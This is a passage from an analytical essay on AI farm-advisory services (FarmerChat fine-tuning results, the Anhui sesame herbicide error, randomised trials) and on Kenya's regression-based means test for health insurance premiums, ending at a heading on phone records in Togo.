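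The farmer knows most of the missing facts and could state them, so they are of Hayek's kind. But each question takes time, and a service that asked about every row would have to ask nine questions even when the farmer had called with only one. Tolerance of loss is the closest to tacit knowledge, because a farmer may know at once that a purchase is too risky for her without being able to say at what price she would accept the risk.

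### Advice broken into single facts

Even where the missing facts are purely agronomic, language models often leave out the details that make advice usable. "Apply fertilizer appropriately" is true and useless. Digital Green, which runs FarmerChat, tried to correct this weakness for farmers in Bihar. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, describe the method:

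1. Software groups similar questions from FarmerChat users. About a fifth of the question types account for 70% of all questions, so these get priority.
2. Experts correct a model's answer to each question and add local details, such as the pesticides approved in the area and planting dates for Bihar. The four reviewers had five to ten years of experience in farm advice.
3. A language model splits each corrected answer into "golden facts". Each one is a single instruction with the details needed to carry it out, such as giving rice its first 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting.
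4. Software merges duplicates and looks for contradictions, and experts re-examine the serious ones.

The 11,966 corrected answers covered 60 crops and yielded 110,723 facts, or about nine per answer. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, by training it further on questions paired with their golden facts. In use, a second model turns the list of facts into a friendly reply and adds safety precautions.

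The team tested the model on 1,197 questions that were not in its training data. Fine-tuning raised recall, the share of the experts' facts that appeared in the model's answer, from 26.2% to 50.3%. It lowered precision, the share of the model's statements that matched a fact on the experts' list, from 64.3% to 53.3%. The remaining statements were unverified, but may still be true. The fine-tuned model made about 14 statements for every ten from the original model. About 6.5 of those 14 were unverified, compared with about 3.6 of the original ten.

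Digital Green considers this a good trade-off, because leaving out a dose or a precaution is more dangerous than adding something slightly imprecise. That is reasonable for safety instructions but less so for pesticides, where one wrong addition can kill a crop. The team checked answers to 200 pesticide questions for contradictions with the experts' facts. The contradiction rate fell from 3.2% to 1.4%, but that is a drop from only about six cases to three. In a blind comparison, agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's answers on 203 of 308 questions, though they could not declare a tie.

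The kind of training data mattered more than the amount. When the team expanded the 12,000 expert-corrected examples to 62,000, mostly with material that models had generated or collected from documents, videos and the web, recall dropped to 23.6%, slightly below the recall of the model with no extra training. With 130,000 examples, recall recovered to 43.8%. A developer who stopped at 62,000 examples might have concluded that local data do not help.

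The models in the study date from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved a recall of 42.1% without fine-tuning, so a current model might need less of it. The study also measured agreement with Digital Green's own experts and did not measure harvests.

### Doses, dates and what can be standardised

The reviewers scored a fifth of the answers twice, which showed where experts disagree. They agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities, such as doses and application rates. They agreed less on timing and on choices between practices, such as organic and chemical pest control. Singh and colleagues give no figure for this lower agreement, but they attribute it to real differences between places and methods rather than careless reviewing.

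Experts may agree on doses only because they learned from the same manual, so their agreement does not establish that doses are general knowledge and timing is local knowledge. Official trials and printed tables give a dose of urea per hectare, so two agronomists will remember the same number, but a particular field may need more or less. Agreement therefore shows which knowledge people have already standardised, and is only indirect evidence of which knowledge they can safely standardise.

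Timing is also easier to standardise than it looks. "21 days after transplanting" is a general rule that uses the farmer's own date, so it works on farms that planted a month apart. "When the soil is moist" leaves the final judgement to someone in the field. Such rules can use a good deal of local knowledge without anyone recording it centrally. A choice between organic and chemical methods, however, may depend on what the farmer can afford or would rather not spray near her house, and asking more experts would not settle that.

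The fine-tuned model did worse on when to harvest than on irrigation or pests. On a scale that combines recall and precision, it scored 61% on irrigation and 56% on pests, but 45% on harvest timing, and only 23% on harvest timing for vegetables. Singh and colleagues offer two explanations in different parts of their study. One is unrecorded knowledge, since the right date depends on the variety, the weather and the market, which fixed facts cannot capture. The other is scarce data, since the training set contained too few examples. The scores cannot separate the two explanations, and the whole comparison used only 211 questions, or about 11 for each of 19 combinations of crop and topic. Collecting several hundred more answers on vegetable harvests would be a fairly cheap way to test them. If the score stayed low, the first explanation would look much stronger.

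Researchers can also use crop simulators to test advice on timing without risking anyone's harvest. *Agri-SAGE* (2026) uses one to compare a language model's recommendations with the official schedule for a region of Karnataka, in southern India. The official schedule fixes sowing dates and fertiliser applications in advance. The simulator calculates what that schedule would have yielded in each of ten years of weather, so that researchers can check whether adjusting the plan to the season would have done better. However, the simulation does not account for shortages of cash or labour.

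Some standardised facts also go out of date. Singh and colleagues warn that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years, and that shifting rainfall makes old planting calendars unreliable. Facts about basic plant nutrition carried over well among the four countries where Digital Green collected answers, but those about pests, approved products and planting dates did not.

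### Why farmers do not follow advice

Sound agronomic advice may be useless to the farmer who receives it. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her damaged maize and asks an app what is wrong. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm but recommends a chemical spray that she cannot afford.

A survey by the research firm 60 Decibels of more than 800 farmers who used the five prototypes in Kenya and Bihar suggests that this is common. Half of those who had not applied the advice said that they lacked the money or could not get the inputs. The farmers were otherwise quite satisfied. The services had an average net promoter score of 60, compared with 46 for digital farming services worldwide. (The score is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who would not.) Those who would not recommend a service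 mainly complained that the information was incomplete or not relevant enough.

The sample was unusually well educated, with 30% holding a university degree or similar qualification. Even so, a third of the farmers found the information hard to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. Difficulty understanding the advice is probably more common among ordinary smallholders, and lack of money may be too. People may also find it easier to tell an interviewer that they could not afford something than that they did not believe in it.

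Collis and colleagues conclude from the answers about money and inputs that the advice was not always tailored enough, and that some farmers need credit or supplies as well as information. Which conclusion applies to a particular farmer depends on whether a cheaper remedy is available. Pethe's farmer could crush armyworm eggs and caterpillars by hand if her plot is small, and an app that knew her budget could have told her so. But if she has several hectares and no help, knowing her budget would not improve the advice much.

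Product names can cause a similar problem. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, which describes tests of FarmerChat in India and Kenya, notes that farmers sometimes cannot get the exact input the service recommends, such as a particular brand of fertiliser. A model could suggest a substitute if somebody entered what was in stock, as it could for a drug that a pharmacy has run out of.

### A good investment that can ruin a farmer

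A farmer may also have the money and be right not to spend it. Suppose that fertiliser for a small plot costs 100, in any currency. In seven seasons out of ten the extra maize sells for 180, and in the other three the rains fail and the fertiliser produces nothing. The average gain per season is

0.7 × 180 + 0.3 × 0 − 100 = 26

A return of 26% in a few months is excellent, and farmers who could buy the fertiliser every season would be richer on average.

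Now take a farmer who has exactly 100 and no way to borrow. There is a 30% chance that she loses everything in the first season and cannot buy fertiliser again. If the first season goes well, she has 180. She spends 100 of it and keeps 80, so a failure in the second season leaves her with too little to continue. The probability that she has to stop by the end of the second season is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51

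The true figure would be worse, because this calculation leaves out any profit her family spends. The fertiliser also fails in the same seasons as the rest of her maize, so she loses the 100 just when she needs it for food. Even a farmer rich enough to buy fertiliser for ten seasons, whatever happened, would have a 15% chance of ending up with less money than she started with.

The Kelly criterion, a formula from the theory of gambling and investment, gives a rough idea of how much she should risk. It calculates the share of a person's savings that makes them grow fastest in the long run if the same gamble is available again and again. Here a success earns 0.8 for each unit spent, so the share is

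0.7 − 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.325

By this rule, a farmer should have about 308 in savings before she spends 100. If she has less, she should buy less fertiliser, provided that half the fertiliser gives about half the benefit. The formula leaves out hunger, so it is probably too risky for a family close to subsistence.

A chatbot that recommends the fertiliser because it is profitable on average has the agronomy right. It could estimate from rainfall records that three seasons in ten are bad, so that figure is not local knowledge. It would still need to find out how much the farmer has saved, which it could do by asking her.

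Research in Ethiopia suggests that this reasoning affects what farmers buy. Dercon and Christiaensen showed in 2005 that the risk of a poor harvest, and of having very little to eat afterwards, could account for low fertiliser use there.

### Hybrid maize in Kenya

Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, examined why many Kenyan farmers did not use hybrid maize and fertiliser, which had raised yields and profits by 40% to 100% at the country's research stations. About 90% of households had tried hybrid seed at some point, on average 19 years earlier, so lack of information was an unlikely reason. At least 30% of households started or stopped using hybrid seed from one survey to the next.

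Suri used surveys of the same households from 1996 to 2004 to estimate how much each would gain. The average return was 60%, before subtracting the cost of getting the seed. Some farmers could expect 150%, while many would gain almost nothing or lose.

The small group of farmers who stood to gain the most from hybrids, with returns of about 150%, did not plant them. They lived far from shops that sold seed and fertiliser, so the cost of obtaining these would have used up most of the benefit. A larger group had lower but still good returns and planted hybrids every season. The farmers who kept switching between hybrids and other seed gained roughly nothing from hybrids after costs, so a small change in the price or supply of seed was enough to make them switch.

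An adviser who knew only the 60% average would have told all the farmers to plant hybrids. That advice would have been wrong for the switchers and right for the remote farmers, though the remote farmers also needed a nearer shop. Nobody had recorded each household's return, and Suri could estimate how returns varied only because many farmers had tried both kinds of seed. A survey of research stations could not have supplied that information.

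Suri's conclusion that the decisions were mostly rational rests on a statistical model that assumes farmers know their own costs and benefits. However, in experiments in western Kenya by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, which Suri discusses, farmers bought more fertiliser when they could pay for it right after harvest, when they had cash, than when it was offered at planting time. The earlier offer raised purchases about as much as halving the price. If fertiliser had not been worth buying, the timing should have made little difference. Some farmers evidently wanted it but had spent the money by the time they needed it. So although farmers can have good reasons to refuse a recommendation, their refusal does not prove that the recommendation was bad.

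### The sesame field in Anhui

Farmers can also make the opposite mistake and follow advice they should have refused. In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, Anhui province, China, asked an AI app how to control weeds and insects in his sesame. He sprayed the mixture it recommended, and by the next day 150 mu (10 hectares) of seedlings were dying faster than the weeds. The most detailed account is *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

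The app had produced a complete plan for spraying the field from the air with two weedkillers and two insecticides. One weedkiller, haloxyfop, kills grasses and generally spares broadleaf plants. The other, fomesafen, kills broadleaf weeds. Soybeans tolerate fomesafen but sesame does not, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* points out that the US Department of Agriculture classes sesame as a broadleaf plant. An agricultural technician told reporters that farmers could use fomesafen around some other crops if they aimed it at the weeds, but that spraying the whole field was certain to kill the crop.

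This was a failure of general agronomy. The farmer had named his crop, and the mixture would have been unsafe for it whatever his soil, savings or weather. The information was not scarce, since someone at a nearby pesticide shop knew that fomesafen was for soybeans. When the farmer complained, the app named fomesafen as the cause. That does not prove the app could have identified the problem in July, because a model can guess the most likely cause once it is told that the sesame has died. But it suggests that checking the plan against the crop before sending it might have caught the mistake.

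A farmer in a rich country could have received the same bad answer, so the case is poor evidence that AI is especially likely to fail where knowledge is unrecorded. That farmer might, however, have been less likely to act on the answer without asking anyone. For this one question, the app did worse than the local alternative of walking to the pesticide shop.

The farmer had used the app for more than a year. He doubted it at first, but its answers on pesticides and fertiliser had been good, and he gradually came to rely on it completely. His experience was weaker evidence of the app's reliability than it felt. A hundred good answers in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%. At a 3% error rate, a farmer who asks several questions a week could expect a wrong answer within months, and some wrong answers destroy a whole crop.

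Small print at the top of the conversation warned that AI answers could be wrong. The farmer told 凤凰网 that he had never noticed it and that a reminder within the answer would have stopped him. The company's customer service said that the app had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the internet. It offered to find out which web page was responsible. The app's plan was for the entire field. Many farmers first test an unfamiliar product on a few rows, which would have revealed the problem within a day at almost no cost.

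### The advice farmers get now

Most farmers cannot easily get a second opinion from an official adviser. In the Indian state of Odisha, about 4,900 government agricultural workers served more than eight million farmers, or one for every 1,600. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only a quarter of the rice farmers surveyed there had asked a government agent for information. Most relied on other farmers and on seed and chemical dealers.

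Estimates for Kenya range from one agent for every 1,000 farmers to one for every 5,000. Pethe also cites research from India in which government officers were 22 times more likely to reach farmers with large holdings than those with less than a hectare. Dealers are easier to find, but they earn money from the products they recommend. The shopkeeper in Chuzhou was right about fomesafen, but farmers have some reason to doubt a shopkeeper who advises them to buy more spray.

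A chatbot's advice should often be compared with advice from a neighbour or dealer, or with no advice at all. In a survey of 450 FarmerChat users in Kenya by 60 Decibels and Digital Green, 87% said they had no good alternative. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* also reports that two thirds of farmers said they had acted on a reply, when interviewers reminded them of their recent questions without showing them the app's replies. Of those, 80% described an action that at least partly matched the app's recommendation.

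So roughly half of the users both acted and described an action in line with the advice. This method is better than asking people whether they found the app useful, but it has no control group, and a farmer who asks when to weed probably intended to weed anyway. Nearly all the users (99%) said they trusted the advice, which shows little about its accuracy. Rural 21 reports that trust rises when advice agrees with farmers' experience and with what other advisers have told them, so farmers may least trust the advice that would teach them something new.

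### Trials of earlier digital advice

Randomised trials can show what farmers would have done without the advice. The best evidence so far is about services that did not use large language models. Cole and colleagues tested Ama Krushi, a free telephone service in Odisha, with 13,675 rice farmers, and invited a random half of them to join. The service sent recorded messages each week, and farmers could record a question and hear an agronomist's answer within a few days. It adjusted the advice to each farmer's main crops, location and type of land, and government agronomists updated the advice as the weather changed.

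Over two main growing seasons, the service raised rice yields by 1.7% and total harvests by 4.1%. Precision Development's *Customized digital advice can help farmers reduce crop loss* puts the increase in harvest at 100 kg of rice, worth $39 at retail prices. These gains are small, but the service was reaching nearly three million farmers by the end of the study.

The benefits depended heavily on the weather. Where too much rain fell in the first year, farmers with the service harvested 9% more than those without it. Where too little fell in the second year, farmers with the service were 21% less likely to lose more than half their crop. The service made no difference where rivers suddenly flooded the fields early in the season, presumably because advice cannot save rice that is already underwater. These results for particular areas are less certain than the overall averages.

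Cole and colleagues took the harvest figures from surveys of the 5,204 farmers who joined the study in 2021, about a fifth of whom dropped out. Satellite estimates for all the farmers also showed a benefit in the first year but none in the second. The researchers think the original plot boundaries no longer gave accurate results because farmers had changed how much land they planted. Several of the researchers have ties to Precision Development, the non-profit that built the service.

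Text messages are cheaper still, and they can also change what farmers buy. Fabregas and colleagues combined six trials of messages recommending lime and fertiliser to 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda, and checked purchases through sales records and discount coupons. On average, the messages multiplied the odds that a farmer followed a recommendation by 1.22. If 10% of farmers would have bought an input anyway, that raises the share to about 12%. A text message in Kenya could cost less than a third of a cent, so the researchers estimate that a large programme would produce benefits worth 46 times its cost. They had no harvest data, so they had to assume how much the inputs would add to yields.

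Adding detail to the messages, such as the fact that the recommendation came from local soil data, had no detectable effect on purchases. Adding a phone call from a field officer had no detectable effect either, though repeating the messages helped a little. The trials measured whether farmers bought the inputs, not whether the inputs suited their fields, so the soil result doesn't show that local knowledge is unimportant. A more accurate recommendation could improve harvests without persuading more farmers to buy.

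The trials also give a reason for caution about the Kenyan FarmerChat survey. When researchers asked farmers whether they had used lime, which was new to most of them, the messages appeared to have a larger effect than they did in purchase records. Some farmers named shops that had not stocked lime that season.

AI services might do better than recorded messages, because they can answer farmers' questions within seconds, including follow-ups. But Ama Krushi relied on agronomists who knew the state and watched the season develop. A chatbot that replaced them with manuals might lose part of what made the service work.

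### Trials of AI advice in progress

Digital Green's early evidence for its chatbot was mainly users' opinions. *Farmer.Chat* (2024) reports that more than 300 people in interviews, focus groups and tests found the system practical and easy to use. Three randomised trials now under way should give better evidence, but none had posted results by the start of December 2026.

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate 2025) describes a trial with about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. Researchers are helping farmers in half the villages to install FarmerChat. In half the villages in each group, farmers also see a video about a local farmer, meant to make them more willing to try something new. The main outcomes are whether farmers use advice, what they know, which practices they adopt and how much control they have over decisions. Harvests and income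 are secondary outcomes. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, the team added two smaller experiments within the FarmerChat villages in April 2026. In 100 villages, Digital Green will introduce the app to more people. In another 100 villages, farmers will meet to compare experiences and give the developers feedback. The second experiment could show whether farmers' corrections make the service more useful. The trial runs until March 2027.

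The Ethiopian trial tests whether it is better to reach farmers directly or through their usual advisers. AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes 317 villages in the Oromia region with about 2,600 farming households. In one group of villages, government extension agents learn to use FarmerChat. In another, the agents also encourage farmers to use it themselves. The remaining villages get neither. The trial, which ends in January 2028, can reliably detect a rise in farm revenue only if it is about 21% or more. Ama Krushi increased harvests by 4%, and a similar benefit from FarmerChat could easily go unnoticed in the revenue figures. A finding of no significant effect would therefore not show that the app had failed.

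The trial in northern Nigeria comes closest to the problem in the fertiliser calculation. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, plan to compare ways of advising 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages. All the households can use a chatbot. In a quarter of the villages, it gives a single estimate of the return on fertiliser (a gain of 26 in the example above). In the rest, it also explains how much the return could vary with the harvest and with prices. Some of these farmers also watch a short video about risk, and others play a game in which they invest in fertiliser and see the results.

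Every household in the trial has a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better than having none. Its main outcomes include fertiliser spending, yields and profit. If farmers who learn about the risk buy less fertiliser, a service that judged itself by how many people followed its recommendations would count that as a failure. But for a household with savings of 100, buying less might be the best result of the advice. The trial is due to finish in December 2027.

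## Estimating household income from a form

Kenya's Social Health Authority has run the country's public health insurance since October 2024, and every resident has to register with it. Employers deduct salaried workers' contributions from their pay. But more than 80% of Kenyan workers are in the informal sector, for example as hawkers, smallholders or casual labourers, and few have payslips or tax records, so the Authority estimates their income from a questionnaire about how they live.

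Economists call such a formula a proxy means test. It estimates a household's income or consumption from things an outsider could check, such as its roof, toilet or radio. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, traces the method to the mid-1990s, when Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped to formalise it. Governments have mostly used it to decide which families should get aid. Kenya uses it to set a price for nearly every household without a salary, so the size of each error matters, as well as whether it puts the household on the wrong side of a poverty line.

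### From the questionnaire to the premium

The calculation has five steps:

1. In 2021 the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics surveyed a representative sample of about 17,000 households and estimated how much each consumed per person. Economists often prefer consumption to income because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings.
2. The formula's designers picked 43 variables, including the sex of the head of the household, the material of the floor and roof, and whether the family owns a radio.
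3. They separated urban from rural households and fitted a linear regression to each group. A linear regression gives every variable a weight, chosen to bring the estimates as close as possible to the recorded values.
4. When a new household registers, software adds up the weights for its answers and converts the total into shillings.
5. The household owes 2.75% of its estimated income, or 300 shillings a month (about $2.30) if that is more.

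The regression in the third step has the form

log(consumption per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

where each x is an answer and each b is its weight. Logarithms stop a few very rich households from dominating the result. They also mean that each answer changes the estimate by a percentage, so a weight of 0.1 on owning a fridge would add about 10%.

Because the minimum premium is 300 shillings a month, any household with a monthly income below 10,909 shillings pays more than 2.75% of it, even if the formula estimates its income correctly. In 2021 the rural poverty line was 3,947 shillings a month, and someone living alone on exactly that amount would owe 7.6% of it.

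### Why the formula overcharges the poorest

Two households that give the same 43 answers get the same estimate, even if one is much poorer than the other. The estimate is roughly an average for households with those answers, so it is too high for the poorest and too low for the richest. The maize model that had no information about drainage made the same kind of error.

The size of the error depends on R², the share of the variation in log consumption that the formula accounts for. Let y be a household's true log consumption, ŷ the estimate, and m the average, which is the same for both. Then

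R² = Var(ŷ) / Var(y)

In a least-squares regression, the errors (y − ŷ) are uncorrelated with the estimates, so the covariance of ŷ and y equals Var(ŷ). The slope of the line that relates the estimates to the true values is this covariance divided by Var(y), which is R² again. So, for households with a given true value y,

average estimate = m + R² × (y − m)

On average, the estimate for a household z standard deviations below the mean is therefore only R² × z standard deviations below it. In rural Kenya, R² is about 0.46, so a household 1.5 standard deviations below the rural mean, poorer than about 93% of rural households, typically gets an estimate only 0.69 standard deviations below it. If log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6, the gap of 0.81 standard deviations is 0.486 in logarithms, so the form typically overestimates the household's consumption by about 63% (e^0.486 ≈ 1.63).

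The urban formula has an R² of about 0.66, so its estimates are less compressed. The table uses the same standard deviation for both groups.

| Household's true position | Typical rural error | Typical urban error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | +91% | +50% |
| 1.5 below | +63% | +36% |
| 1 below | +38% | +23% |
| Average | 0% | 0% |
| 1 above | −28% | −18% |
| 2 above | −48% | −34% |

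Individual households vary around these figures. About one in six rural households 1.5 standard deviations below average would get an estimate more than 2.2 times their true consumption.

These results assume that log consumption and the estimates roughly follow bell curves, and that new households resemble those in the survey and answer truthfully. The standard deviation of 0.6 is a plausible round number rather than a published figure. With 0.5, the overestimate would be 50% instead of 63%. An overestimate does not always change the bill. For example, a household with 6,000 shillings a month pays the minimum of 300 whether the formula puts its income at 6,000 or 9,800.

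Dividing each estimate's distance from the average by R² would spread the estimates back out and remove the systematic overcharge, but it would also magnify the random errors. For rural households, the typical error in log consumption would be almost 1.5 times as large as before, and larger than if the Authority had assumed that everyone had average consumption. Reducing both kinds of error at once would require more informative answers.

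### Rebuilding the formula

The government published a version of the formula in March 2024 but did not say which household traits went into it. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told reporters that it "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian".

Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) summarises the newsroom's audit with Africa Uncensored and the Guardian. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked the Authority for the algorithm's variables and their weights. It got no reply until the Ombudsman, who handles complaints against public bodies, intervened. In November the Authority named the 2021 survey as its training data and disclosed the variables and the type of regression, but not the weights.

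The reporters could calculate weights themselves, because running the same regression on the same data should give nearly the same result. They obtained the survey from the statistics bureau, fitted the urban and rural regressions to 80% of the households, and tested them on the remaining 20%. Academics at Kent, Georgetown and Delft reviewed the work.

As the algebra predicts, the replica overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and underestimated it for more than 60% of the richest. Its estimates were correct for 16% of the poorest. The reporters also measured exclusion errors, meaning poor households that the formula classed as not poor. The formula placed 39% of the poorest two-fifths of households outside that group, and more than half of the poorest quarter outside that quarter.

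Random selection would have missed 60% and 75% of them respectively, so the questionnaire does provide some useful information. The Kenyan formula is not unusually bad either. Lighthouse Reports cites a study commissioned by the Australian aid agency in which proxy means tests in four countries missed between 44% and 71% of poor households.

A working paper by people close to the project had given much lower error rates. Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025), in *Social protection in Kenya*, set out to design a means test for the health ministry. According to the paper's original abstract, a programme aimed at the poorest quarter would exclude only 2.7% of them, and one aimed at the poorest 40% would exclude 25.9%. The paper used a somewhat different kind of regression, and perhaps different cut-offs, but the cut-offs would have to be very different to explain the gap between 2.7% and more than half.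 The authors withdrew the paper in May 2026, and the withdrawal notice gives no reason.

Poor households were most likely to be missed if they had something more common among better-off households, such as electricity, a secondary education or a home in a richer county. One elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals, but they have a brick house with an iron roof, a covered toilet and a radio, and he once completed a year of vocational school. The replica would charge them more than 2.5 times what they should pay. The estimate for a young farmhand in Meru County, who walks four kilometres to work and eats less than she would like, was nearly twice her true income, partly because she had finished high school and had electricity.

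The Authority's own software may include steps that the replica lacks, such as filling in missing answers or adjusting the results afterwards. The reporters also tested the replica on answers that survey interviewers had collected. Real applicants fill in the form themselves, sometimes with help, and may make mistakes or understate what they own. The Authority says it tries to take some answers from government databases instead. These differences could change the error rates, but a regression with a similar R² would still pull estimates towards the average.

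### The consultants' repairs

Shortly before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight examined the formula for the Authority and called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". According to the full investigation in The Elephant, the consultants found that the survey included too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas. They also thought the survey was out of date because Kenyans had been through several economic shocks since it was done.

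There was no time for another national survey, so IDinsight proposed changes to the method. A first model would sort households into low, middle and high income, and further models would place each household in a narrower band. Fixed rules would override some of the results. For example, a household whose head was retired or not working would go straight into the 5,000 to 10,000 shilling band.

IDinsight and the reporters disagree about whether this helped. IDinsight reported a slight improvement overall and a 7% improvement for low-income households, though it did not guarantee better results at launch. When the reporters rebuilt the revised system, they found that it put 47% of households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the original regression, and overcharged a larger share of low-income households. Lighthouse Reports does not make clear whether the 47% and 54% figures cover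 all households or only poor ones.

Both findings could be right. IDinsight had collected some new data, while the reporters tested the changes against the 2021 survey, which the consultants considered out of date. A correction for what had happened since 2021 would look like an error in that test. But IDinsight said it could not give accuracy figures without current data from a representative sample, so its 7% is weak evidence too.

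It is also unclear whether the Authority adopted the changes. In November 2025, more than a year after IDinsight delivered them, the Authority described the original regression as the one in use.

### Why the designers accepted overcharges

David Khaoya, who co-wrote the withdrawn paper, was a health economist on the team that first designed the tool. He told the reporters that the government had to choose whether to classify rich or poor households correctly, and chose the rich. The reason he gave was that a rich person whose bill is too low "will never own up", whereas a poor person whose bill is too high can appeal.

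This argument is sensible if appeals work, because a poor household can then supply the missing information and has a strong reason to do so. But the household has to know that it can appeal, find the time, and pay or go without cover until somebody replies. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, appealed through an automated line after struggling to pay while pregnant. The Authority turned her down without giving a reason. Khaoya's argument depends on how often appeals succeed, which one refusal cannot show.

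Some people cannot wait for an appeal. Peris Nduta, who washed other people's clothes for a living near a Nairobi rubbish dump, registered only after badly breaking her leg. She needed an operation and had to pay a year's premium of 7,800 shillings (650 a month). Her friends raised less than half. She went home and had the operation a week later, but has not been able to afford further payments or aftercare.

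The government's preference for catching the rich is hard to find in the formula the Authority disclosed. An ordinary regression treats the rich and poor ends alike, and the replica underestimated the consumption of most of the richest households. The preference could have affected where the designers set a cut-off, or a later adjustment that the Authority has not published. One engineer told the reporters that officials, after seeing how much money the system would raise, asked whether it could have "a higher yield".

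### The Authority's defence

When the Authority replied to the investigation in May 2026, its best argument was a comparison with the insurance scheme it had replaced. Informal workers who joined the old scheme paid a flat fee of 500 shillings a month. As Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, the Authority said the fee took up to 5% of an informal worker's income, while some high earners paid as little as 0.17%.

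A household on 10,000 shillings a month would have paid 500 shillings, or 5% of its income, under the old scheme. It would now pay the minimum of 300 shillings if its income were estimated correctly. If the formula overestimated its income by 63%, it would pay 448 shillings, which is about 50% more than it should owe but still less than the old fee. It would pay more than before only if the overestimate exceeded 82%. By this comparison, an inaccurate means test can still be fairer than a flat fee, although informal workers were free not to join the old scheme.

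The Authority also said that 92% of informal households had premiums of 850 shillings or less.

| Monthly premium in shillings | Share of informal households | Monthly income this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 300–500 | 45% | Up to about 18,200 |
| 501–850 | 47% | About 18,200 to 30,900 |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% | About 36,400 to 127,200 |
| Above 3,500 | 0.4% | More than about 127,300 |

These figures describe the estimates, so they cannot show whether the estimates are right. A formula that pushed every household's estimated income towards the middle would also produce many modest premiums and very few high ones. The table shows that about 55% of informal households have a premium above the old flat fee. Some can no doubt afford it. But a community health promoter who registers people in a poor part of Nairobi told the reporters that most of those people get a premium of 650 shillings, which can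 be a tenth or more of the income of someone living below the poverty line.

The Authority pointed to other protections. The government pays the whole premium for households its social protection department identifies as destitute, and informal workers can pay in instalments. Instalments help families with irregular earnings, but they do not correct a premium that is too high.

### What has happened since

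In March 2026, shortly before the investigation appeared, Kenya's High Court ruled that the government had launched the insurance scheme too early and that patients had been denied care, including dialysis and cancer treatment. According to Capital FM's *Court rebukes govt over hurried SHIF rollout, demands quarterly progress reports* (2026), the judge let the scheme continue because more than 18.7 million people had registered by early 2025. He ordered the government to introduce fair means testing for informal workers and to file a plan within 90 days, by late June. The government does not seem to have published one.

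In July President William Ruto abandoned a different means test, which had set how much support university students received. He said the test "made most of our universities almost close down". allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that a senator, Boni Khalwale, asked for the same reversal in health insurance. The government has not agreed. In August the Authority told households without a salary that they still had to complete the means test to keep their cover, according to Education News' *SHA directs non-salaried Kenyans to update records, maintain contributions for healthcare cover*.

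The Authority responded to the investigation by promising to refine the formula as it collected more household data (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). The Authority has not announced a replacement. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), published in late November, describes the questionnaire as still in use, with the same 2.75% rate and the same minimum.

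The guide also shows how few people pay. Ruto told parliament in November that 33.7 million Kenyans were registered, but at the end of March only 4.78 million people were active contributors. By then, about 4.2 million salaried workers and 12.6 million people from the informal sector had registered as main members. If most of the salaried workers were up to date, very few of the informal ones could have been. Some may not have paid because they were overcharged. Others may have thought insurance was not worth even a correct premium, or had no cash when it was due.

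### Kenyan data and missing answers

Kenya's own statistics bureau collected the training data in Kenya, so data from rich countries cannot explain these errors. A formula can misjudge local people even when it was trained only on local data.

Scarce data probably explains part of the problem. If IDinsight was right about the sample, a new survey with more households from the poorest areas would improve the weights, and up-to-date figures would correct the average. But 17,000 households is already a large sample for estimating 43 weights for town and country. Before withdrawing their paper, Ng'ang'a and Khaoya reported that their formula fitted new households about as well as those used to build it. That usually means a formula already captures most of the useful information in the answers to its questions. If so, more answers to the same questions would barely change R² or the pull towards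 the average.

The rest of the problem comes from what the form leaves out. Two families with the same roof and radio may have different means because one has a son sending money from Nairobi and the other is paying off a hospital bill. The families know this and could say so, so it is the kind of knowledge Hayek described. But unlike a farmer asking when to plant, they have a reason to mislead, because a lower estimate means a lower premium. This is why officials running a means test ask about walls and toilets, much as French assessors once counted windows. The test's designers gave up some information to get answers that an official could check.

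Visible traits seem to predict income less well in the countryside, where R² is 0.46, than in cities, where it is 0.66. Rural families may live in similar houses even when their harvests and earnings differ, although the survey results alone do not establish this. If better questions raised the rural R² to the urban level, the typical overestimate for the household in the example would fall from 63% to 36%. Neighbours may know which families are struggling, and some programmes let communities decide who counts as poor.

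Deciding who counts as one household can take local knowledge. Under *The Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024* (Kenya Gazette, 2024), a man with two wives owes a separate premium for each, set by the means test. Whether the two women run separate homes or share a kitchen and an income affects what the family can afford.

Any regression with an R² of 0.46 would compress incomes just as much in Denmark, but Denmark has tax records and does not need to estimate incomes from household details such as toilets. Kenya lacks income records, so it has to rely on the formula's compressed estimates.

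### Phone records in Togo

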